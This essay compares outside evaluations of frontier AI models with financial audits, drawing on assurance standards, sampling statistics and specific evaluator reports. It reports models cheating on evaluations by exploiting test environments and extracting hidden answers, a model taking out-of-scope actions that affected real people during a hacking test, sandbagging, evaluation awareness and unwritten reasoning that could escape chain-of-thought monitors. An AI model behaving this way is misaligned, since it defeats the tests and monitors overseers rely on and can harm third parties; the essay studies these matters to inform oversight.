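# Can third-party evaluations of AI models replace an independent auditor's opinion on AI risk?

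## Why boards look to outside evaluators of AI models

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is accountable for how the managers run the business. Most directors of a large company do not work there. They have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year, and learn about the company mainly from papers its managers write.

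The managers a board supervises also supply the board's information. For company accounts, outside audits have long helped with this problem. Managers prepare the financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the underlying records and signs a short formal opinion on whether the statements are fair. Directors can then rely on that opinion, within the limits of company law, without checking the records themselves.

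Boards of companies that develop AI face risks that the accounts do not cover. The most capable models may be able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Somebody has to judge how large those dangers are before a model goes on sale, and part-time directors can't do it themselves. The work takes engineers, a lot of computing power, specialists in fields like virology, and often a copy of the model without its safeguards. Even keeping up with the paperwork is hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the tests of the models and the results in more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of those tests in-house.

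Anthropic also brings in outside testers and uses their input in its launch decisions. OpenAI has done the same since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one of the reasons. These testers are the obvious candidates for the auditor's role.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free access to their models. It mainly studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and how much software and research work they can do unaided. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would catch them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of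 control* lists 15 evaluations going back to March 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Apollo Research began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that gave it a legal home. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet. Apollo asks its clients to pay a fair market price (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It has also set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

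Apollo Research made its name testing models for scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Directors may still think of the company mainly as a tester of finished models, but *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second, behind research into whether and how future models will scheme, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

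Two evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is publicly funded. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how well their safeguards work. It is also one of METR's funders, so the evaluators are not entirely separate from one another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and is federally funded. It concentrates on capabilities that matter for national security, mostly hacking and biology.

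Some evaluators specialize in one area of risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit that depends largely on philanthropic grants, works on biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions of the kind that come up when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. OpenAI counts the test among the outside benchmarks that supplement its own testing.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

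Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it told customers that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. "Tested" could mean many things, so the details of what METR did matter.

METR (2026) examined one danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research itself. It set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it reliably does what its developers want) or verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies. It also did not cover weapons or hacking.

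Under an unpaid agreement, METR could use Opus 5.5 for 10 business days through an API, a remote connection that lets a tester send tasks to the model and receive its output while the model stays on the developer's machines. This access helps mostly with checking the claim about what Opus 5.5 could do. Prompting the model can't show whether research at Anthropic had already sped up, because that is a question about the company.

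Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A capable model can look weak if it is poorly set up, so testers connect it to software (a "harness") that lets it run code, use tools and correct its mistakes. METR gave Opus 5.5 five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a dataset of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning. Developers can help with elicitation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own harness and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

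Scoring sounds like the mechanical part, and the June evaluation shows that it isn't. METR's usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by methods the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and the score depends heavily on what one does about it:

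| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement that relies partly on figures from the company being evaluated.

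After the evaluator scores a model, the developer comments on the draft report. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI had more control over the June report, because its communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusions as a result. Auditors also discuss their drafts with management, so a developer's comments aren't suspicious in themselves.

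Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on the day of the model's release, included METR's summary of its work on the model. The executive summary reported that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

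According to Anthropic, the outside testing found nothing that contradicted the company's own determination. That does not mean anyone outside the company verified the determination, and METR had ruled out verifying compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic had used nearly the same words three weeks earlier about METR's testing of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Testing a model, reviewing a report, assessing a company

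The Opus 5.5 evaluation mainly tested a model. People also use "external evaluation" for two different jobs, and a director who confuses them will overestimate how much checking a developer has had.

One kind of outside evaluation is the review of a risk report, the developer's own written argument about how much risk its models pose. The reviewer mainly judges whether that argument is sound. In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shared an unredacted copy. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised one of 3 March, and it committed to publishing an updated review if the public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. This kind of review is closer to an audit than model testing is, because an outsider judges a claim made by management.

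Such reviews can be partial, though, and they can be late. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report each dealt with one section. METR published the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. Anthropic had already pointed to that August report in September, when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in the Opus 5.5 system card. Customers therefore had the model for four weeks before METR's review of the misalignment section came out. (Anthropic may of course have had METR's comments sooner.)

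The other job is assessing how the company trains its models, what its own staff use them for, and whether anyone would notice if something went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A test of the finished model comes too late to address risks from internal use and doesn't assess the company's procedures.

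So far, each outside assessment has covered only part of a company. METR published work in March in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading developers committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and the pilot follows that commitment.

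METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the deepest published look inside an AI developer, though it addressed only one question about the company. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data on training and computing power, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. According to his summary, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

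METR had asked much the same question about Opus 5.5 six weeks before. After reading the new report, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The September and November publications do not flatly contradict each other. If AI explains most but not all of a doubling, AI's contribution is less than a doubling, and Mowshowitz puts the estimate in the September system card at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Still, a director who had read only the one sentence in the September executive summary would have been much less worried than one who read the November report.

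METR warned readers of its June report against taking the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also called the evaluation an excellent step forward. A director can't tell from these statements how much weight to give the report when deciding whether to launch the model. Directors already have an established answer for how much weight to give an auditor's opinion on the accounts. The question is whether a board can treat an evaluator's report the same way.

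## What an audit opinion asserts and how it is supported

An auditor's report on a large company can run to several pages, but the opinion is only a sentence or two. The auditor usually writes that, in their opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position and results, in accordance with a named set of accounting rules. Auditing standards govern when an auditor may write that sentence, and most of its phrases have a technical meaning.

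### The five elements of assurance

An audit of accounts is one type of assurance engagement, in which an independent professional checks someone's claim so that other people can rely on it more. Accountants do similar work on sustainability reports and companies' computer controls. The international standard for subjects other than past accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). An accounting firm that gave a formal conclusion on an AI developer's risk report would probably follow this standard.

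The five elements of an assurance engagement are three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. The three parties are whoever is responsible for the subject matter (usually management), the practitioner who examines it, and the users who will rely on the result. They needn't belong to three different organisations. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), counts a company's managers and its board as separate parties. So the three parties can be a company's managers, its board, and an outsider the board hires to check the managers' claims about AI risk.

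The subject matter has to be something that people can identify and measure consistently, and that leaves evidence. The stock in a warehouse on 31 December meets these conditions, but a company's "safety culture" probably doesn't, at least until somebody specifies what to measure.

Criteria are the agreed standard for judging the claim. For accounts, they are the accounting rules, which fill thousands of pages and were not written by the company. According to the audit firm MHA, ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" here means roughly that two competent people applying the criteria to the same facts would get similar answers. A company may develop its own criteria for an ISAE 3000 engagement, but the practitioner must decide whether they are suitable before taking the job, and the report's users must be able to see them.

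Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. A letter sent directly from the bank to the auditor is more reliable evidence of a bank balance than a manager's word or a printout the manager hands over. The last element is a written report containing the practitioner's conclusion.

The phrase "in all material respects" limits an audit opinion to misstatements that could reasonably change what readers decide based on the accounts, so the accounts may still contain smaller errors. To set the threshold, auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $200 million before tax, that would be $10 million, and the auditor would add up the smaller errors to see whether together they reach it. A much smaller error can also be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit. Money gives accountants a common unit for nearly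 everything they check, but it is much less obvious what a 5% error in a risk report would be.

### Audits, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

An audit aims at reasonable assurance, which IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. A review aims at limited assurance, which is lower. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, as reproduced by the study site Masomo Msingi, uses "audit" and "review" to distinguish these two levels when the subject is past accounts. ISAE 3000 allows the same two levels for other subjects, and the European Union chose limited assurance when it required companies to obtain outside checks on their sustainability reports.

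Suppose a company claims to hold $50 million of inventory. In an audit, the auditor would watch the company count it, recount a sample, check prices against suppliers' invoices and perhaps test the controls over deliveries. The auditor would then conclude that the figure is fairly stated. In a review, the accountant would mostly question managers, compare the figure with last year's and follow up anything odd. Because this work gathers less evidence, the accountant would give the weaker conclusion that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

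Agreed-upon procedures are a different service and give no assurance. The client and the accountant agree in advance what the accountant will do, such as count the pallets in ten named aisles and compare the totals with the stock register. The accountant then reports the findings, for example that eight aisles matched and two were each one pallet short, but does not conclude whether the $50 million is right. The reader has to decide what the two missing pallets mean and whether those ten aisles were the right place to look. These reports can be very useful to someone who knows what question they need answered. They can also mislead, because readers may mistake a page of precise findings from a respected firm for a favorable audit opinion.

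### Four forms of opinion

When an auditor is satisfied, it gives an unmodified opinion, usually called a clean opinion. Otherwise it gives one of three other opinions, depending on what went wrong and how widespread the problem is.

| What went wrong | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has the evidence, and the accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
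| The auditor can't get the evidence it needs | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

"Pervasive" is hard to apply. Under IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the South African regulator's text of the international standard, a problem is pervasive if the auditor judges that it isn't confined to particular items, or that it is confined but affects a substantial proportion of the accounts. A gap in the notes is pervasive if the missing information is fundamental to understanding the accounts. There is no formula, and CPA Ireland, a professional body, tells its members that the decision is entirely up to the auditor's judgement.

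A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair "except for" a stated problem, such as overvalued stock in one overseas warehouse. If the parent company has left a large subsidiary out of the group accounts, nearly every total will be wrong, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts are not fair.

With a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The accounts might be correct, but the auditor couldn't find out, perhaps because a failed computer system left no usable record of what customers owed. Auditors call such an obstacle a scope limitation. If management caused it by refusing access, the auditor must ask management to reconsider and, if that fails, tell the board. If access is still refused and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor has to resign where it can and otherwise disclaim. It can't sign a clean opinion on just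 the parts it could examine.

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the prospect of one gives managers a strong reason to correct the figures or hand over the records before the auditor signs. Much of an audit's value probably comes from such corrections, which outsiders never see.

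### The audit risk model

An auditor can't check every transaction, so it has to decide how much checking is enough. The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, divides the problem into parts. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. It depends on three others:

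- Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. An estimate of future loan losses has more of it than a bank balance.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists.

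The PCAOB describes audit risk only as a "function" of these risks and gives no formula. Textbooks multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor wants audit risk of no more than 5%, a conventional target. It sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case, and after testing the company's controls, it sets control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 10%.

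Among 1,000 companies like this one, all would have a material misstatement without controls. Their controls stop half of them, which leaves 500. The auditor has to find at least 450 of those, so that no more than 50, or 5% of the original 1,000, are missed. This assumes that managers correct whatever the auditor finds. If they all refused, the auditor would sign clean opinions on only 550 companies, and 50 of those opinions, about 9%, would be wrong.

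Auditors can influence only detection risk. Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and auditors can only assess them. An auditor who doesn't test the controls has to set control risk at 100%, which limits detection risk to 5%. If testing shows that the controls are excellent and control risk is 20%, detection risk can rise to 25%.

A lower detection risk means more or better testing. Auditors usually test a sample of items, for which the American standard is the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. Say the auditor would be worried if 5% of a company's invoices were wrong. If exactly 5% are wrong, a random sample of 45 invoices will miss all the bad ones about 10% of the time, since 0.95 to the power of 45 is roughly 0.10. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs 59 invoices. (Real audits weight the sample by value and allow for some errors, but the principle is the same.)

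Nobody can measure inherent or control risk to the nearest percentage point, and many auditors only grade them as high, medium or low. The model is more useful as a discipline than as a calculation, because it requires auditors to state how much they rely on the company's own controls and to do more work when they can rely on them less.

The numbers are also least trustworthy where someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Managers who commit fraud can often override the controls, so an estimate of control risk based on honest mistakes will be too low. They can also forge the invoices in the sample. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, SEC staff remind auditors to work out how management could commit and conceal a fraud. The staff also report shortcomings in how auditors have done this. Tests of AI models have a similar problem, because a model may recognise when it is being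 tested.

### What an opinion does not promise

It is easy to read too much into a clean opinion. IAASA's *ISA 200* (2023), the Irish regulator's version of the standard on the auditor's objectives, rules out any assurance about the company's future viability. The auditor also doesn't vouch for how well the managers run the business. A badly run company with a failing product can get a clean opinion every year, as long as its accounts show the losses properly.

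The going-concern assessment is the closest an auditor comes to making a forecast. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business for the foreseeable future, and the auditor has to conclude whether there is a material uncertainty about that. But according to IRBA's *ISA 570 (Revised)*, auditors are less able to detect misstatements about future events than about past ones.

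A board most wants a forecast of whether a new model will help somebody build a weapon, or act against its users, once millions of people have it. An auditor would be very reluctant to sign an opinion on such a forecast. An auditor could more readily give an opinion on a claim about the present or the past, such as that the developer ran the tests its safety framework requires and the results were below the stated thresholds. A board could have excellent assurance on that claim and still release a dangerous model if the thresholds were set wrongly.

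Under the IFAC standard, an audit does not relieve management or the board of their own duties.

### How often audits fall short

It would be unfair to compare AI evaluations with an audit in which everything goes to plan. The PCAOB goes back over a selection of audits every year. It lists an audit in Part I.A of its inspection reports when the auditor, at the time it signed, had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. In 2025, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and found such deficiencies in 23% of them. The rate varied enormously between types of firm:

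| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC), US | 20% | 8% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Unaffiliated non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Large audit firms don't necessarily do good audits. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two American firms by size after the Big Four.

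An auditor's opinion can be right even if the audit was deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a consumer goods company where Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the company's revenue. The revenue figure may still have been right. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the American audit profession's own body, emphasizes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. Around 40 of the 312 were deficient. The low number of restatements is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures and have no direct access to its books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. One in 312 is therefore the minimum share of these audits where the accounts were wrong.

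The sample is also skewed, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for looking risky. All three deficient audits came from that group, so the deficiency rate for ordinary audits may well be lower than the headline figure. But inspectors look at only part of each audit, so they will miss some problems.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the sudden improvement. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he argues that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been about 17%, rather than 8%, if the trend since 2022 had continued. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. Kramer points out that the SEC has meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and he suspects that either body may have blocked some of the inspectors' findings. He admits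 this is speculation, since the process is confidential. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Audit deficiency rates depend partly on how strict the inspectors are. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* reports that the all-firm rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 40% in 2022. According to an article reposted on CAalley, a site for Indian accountants, audit firms privately attributed part of this rise to inspectors flagging minor errors they would once have let go. The trend is worse outside the US. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a worldwide survey of audit regulators, who found problems in 26% of the audits they inspected in 2022 and 35% in 2025.

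Sometimes an audit fails outright. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave the energy trader Enron clean opinions year after year. In November 2001 Enron announced that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, largely because it had left out partnerships that belonged in its accounts. It told investors not to rely on the audit reports for 1997 to 2000, and filed for bankruptcy within a month. Andersen's judgement of materiality had contributed to the failure. Andersen had proposed $51 million of corrections to the 1997 accounts, when Enron's net income was $105 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen treated them as immaterial, measuring them against a "normalised" profit that left out unusual items. Until the restatement, a director reading Enron's clean opinions had no way to tell them from sound ones.

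Congress created the PCAOB in response. Audit opinions are fallible, and an unknown number of current ones lack proper support. Directors still rely on them, and reasonably so, because a shared standard defines what the auditor should have done and somebody checks afterwards whether the auditor did it.

### The argument

If that is why an audit opinion is worth relying on, an evaluation of an AI model can stand in for one only if it has:

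1. an assertion by management, and criteria for judging it
2. sufficient evidence
3. independence from the developer
4. accountability for error, so that the evaluator stands to lose something if its work is bad
5. a conclusion that different readers will interpret alike

In this argument, each of the five conditions is necessary. An evaluation that lacks one may still be extremely useful, and a board would be silly to ignore it, but directors couldn't rely on it as they rely on an auditor. Anyone who thinks they can would need to show either that evaluations meet all five conditions or that the missing ones don't matter.

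The second option is more promising than it may look, because an assurance engagement doesn't always require an assertion from management. In what ISAE 3000 calls a direct engagement, management makes no claim, and the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria. An evaluator could do the same with a model but would still need criteria, so a critic can reject only the half of that premise that requires an assertion.

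Independence matters because readers can't redo the auditor's work. Auditors aren't allowed to own shares in their clients, for example, because readers would have no other way to know that a financial interest hadn't influenced the auditor's judgement. If an evaluator published its tests and anyone with access to the model could rerun them, it would matter less who paid for them. Similarly, the international standard on agreed-upon procedures doesn't require the accountant to be independent, presumably because the accountant reports facts and gives no opinion. But most of what METR concluded about Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rested on judgement, and part of it on information from the developer that outsiders couldn't see.

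Critics will probably attack the premise about accountability first. Auditors face lawsuits and discipline, but a small nonprofit whose only asset is its credibility might be just as careful without either. Critics could also argue that fear of lawsuits makes professionals write less informative reports. But reputation encourages care only if errors come to light, and a mistaken judgement that a model is safe may go unnoticed for a long time or come to light in a disaster.

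A standard conclusion matters most to readers who can't ask questions, such as investors and customers. A board can question the evaluator in detail and hire its own adviser to explain the answers, and it may well learn more that way than from one sentence of approved wording. The premise that a standard conclusion matters therefore looks weaker for directors than for the public. It gets stronger when a board wants to compare two evaluators, or this year's model with last year's.

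The demand for sufficient evidence seems indispensable, but what counts as sufficient depends on the claim. One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but it takes far more evidence to show that it can't, which is usually the conclusion the board hopes for.

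## What a pre-deployment evaluation can establish about risk

An auditor checks management's claim against the accounting rules. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, it chose the tasks itself and did not use Anthropic's thresholds. This is like an auditor counting a company's inventory by their own method and reporting a total, leaving the reader to work out what it means for the accounts.

### Assertions and criteria

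Evaluators can get closer to an audit when the developer has made a claim they can check. A safety framework is only a policy, but applying it to a particular model produces such a claim. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in June METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met that threshold, which is close in form to an audit opinion.

A risk report gives an outsider more to work with. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four narrower claims support Claim 3, including one about experience with earlier models. An accountant would recognise all of these as assertions. A reviewer can also find fault with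 such claims. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

The criteria for judging these assertions are weaker than the assertions themselves. "Low" and "very unlikely" work as criteria only if two competent reviewers would apply them the same way, which is hard to achieve for a catastrophe that has never happened. Claim 7 in the August report is that Anthropic's threat modeling is "sufficient". A reviewer can have an informed view on that, but there is no standard that defines what counts as sufficient.

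ISAE 3000 allows a developer to write the criteria, but the developer's ability to change them later is a problem. Anthropic's August report lists updates since the previous report to its thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons, because people often set a threshold badly when the capability doesn't exist yet. But when a company changes an accounting policy, it normally has to recalculate last year's figures under the new policy, so that readers can see how much of the change in profit comes from the new rule. A board could similarly ask the developer to state how each model would have fared under the old threshold.

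The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers supplies some external criteria. As Apollo Research (2026) summarises it, developers must evaluate models with high scientific and technical rigor, minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, and build in safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These requirements are mostly about how to test, and they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. They would help a reviewer decide whether a developer had tested properly, though the reviewer would still have to judge much of what counts as "high rigor".

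Pre-deployment evaluations therefore partly meet the first condition. An evaluator has an assertion and some criteria if it checks a risk report or a stated threshold, but if it only measures what a model can do, somebody else has to turn that measurement into a claim about risk.

### From capability to risk

A capability test provides evidence about only part of the risk. Suppose a model answers hard practical questions about virology better than most specialists do. For this to lead to an attack, somebody has to want to carry one out, get past the model's safeguards, do the laboratory work and avoid being caught. In the terms of the audit risk model, the test result informs an estimate of inherent risk but has little bearing on control risk, which depends on the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

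A low score supports a much shorter argument, because if the model can't do the dangerous thing, nobody needs to know whether it would try or whether the safeguards would hold. METR relied on this argument in June when it concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment. It thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. A board can therefore rely on the argument less with each generation of models. The argument that replaces it has to rest on how a model tends to behave or how well the company contains it, and both are harder to test.

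High scores can mislead too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the task or its environment. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, on a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt the evaluation data instead of solving the problems. This behaviour clearly demonstrates some capability, but perhaps not the one the benchmark was supposed to measure.

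### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 300 runs where it could do something harmful, and the model never does. How low must its failure rate be?

If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 4.9%. A model that failed 1% of the time or more would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what one believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*.

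| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To bound the failure rate at one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million runs without a failure. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, so it would have had to do 300,000 runs a day. Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. Whether that matters depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a rude answer to a break-in.

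By the same arithmetic, the auditor in the last section could stop at 59 invoices because a few wrong ones wouldn't have been material. But a board worried about catastrophe wants to know about even a single rare failure.

Small samples are enough to find common failures but can miss rare ones. In a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those actions affected real people and organisations. If the true rate had been 1%, a test of 43 runs would have missed the behaviour about 65% of the time.

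### Test tasks are not a sample of use

The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter. An auditor can come close to random sampling by drawing from the company's list of all its invoices. Evaluators have no list of everything people will ask a model to do next year, so they write the tasks themselves or choose them from existing collections, and often run each one many times.

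Repeating scenarios makes the sample look larger than it is. If an evaluator runs 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the model behaves the same way in every run of a given scenario, the 300 runs amount to 10 observations. Even if the evaluator had drawn the 10 scenarios at random, a clean result would only put an upper bound of about 26% on the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaves. UK AISI gives a similar caution about its own tests of whether Claude models sabotage research, noting that they cover only a limited number of scenarios.

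Testers usually try to make the model misbehave. They give it opportunities and temptations that ordinary users wouldn't, and often switch off its safeguards. Finding no failures in 300 such scenarios is therefore better evidence of safety than finding none in 300 ordinary conversations. But malicious users also try to make the model misbehave, and they have more time. They can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, so the average failure rate hardly matters to them.

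The statistics are still useful because they limit how much reassurance a clean result can give by itself. To claim more, the developer has to argue, for instance, that the model lacks a skill the failure would require or that other controls would catch the failure.

### Differences between the tested model and the model in use

Elicitation is never perfect, so a capability score is better read as a minimum than as the most the model can do. Anyone who builds a better harness after release may get the model to do more. The safety margins in the EU's code are a sensible response, but how wide they should be depends on how much more the model could do with better elicitation, which the tester doesn't know.

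A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers have mostly looked for it by reading the model's chain of thought. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what is known about sandbagging comes from chains of thought. IAPS also notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and help with the infrastructure for evaluating those same models, so a misaligned model could in principle sabotage its own evaluation.

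Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence because models need it less. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on research that UK AISI published in December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan to underperform without leaving a record, although the experiment doesn't show that any model did.

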